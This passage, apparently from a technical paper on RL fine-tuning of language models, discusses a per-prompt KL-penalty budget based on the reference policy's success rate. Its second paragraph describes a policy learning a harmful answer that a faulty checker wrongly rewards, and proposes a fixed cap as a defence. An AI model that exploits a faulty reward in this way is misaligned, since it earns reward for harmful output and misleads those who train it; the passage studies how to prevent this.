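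Matrenok and colleagues adjust the penalty to the reference's success rate on each prompt, which is the closest existing practice to computing a budget from $\varepsilon_u$. With $k=4$, the effective coefficient is about $\lambda/4$ on a prompt where success stays rare, and $250\lambda$ on one where the optimum succeeds 90% of the time. Estimating the success rates added at most 5% to training time. On coding tasks, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the method produced the same trade-off between single and repeated attempts as on mathematics.

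Its rule has a drawback if the reward is faulty. The rule measures success by the reward, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the reference policy rarely earns a reward. If the only rewarded answer to such a prompt is a harmful one that the checker wrongly accepts, the weaker penalty makes that answer easier to learn. This is a good reason to keep a separate fixed cap on prompts where a mistake would be dangerous.

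Collecting comparisons between the reference's own answers doesn't change any of these caps, but it helps RLHF select good answers within the budget. Supervised training changes the reference, so comparisons collected beforehand may no longer match its answers. A team that wants both remedies should therefore finish supervised training first, then sample the new reference and use those samples both to estimate $\varepsilon_u$ and $\varepsilon_h$ and to give raters pairs to compare.
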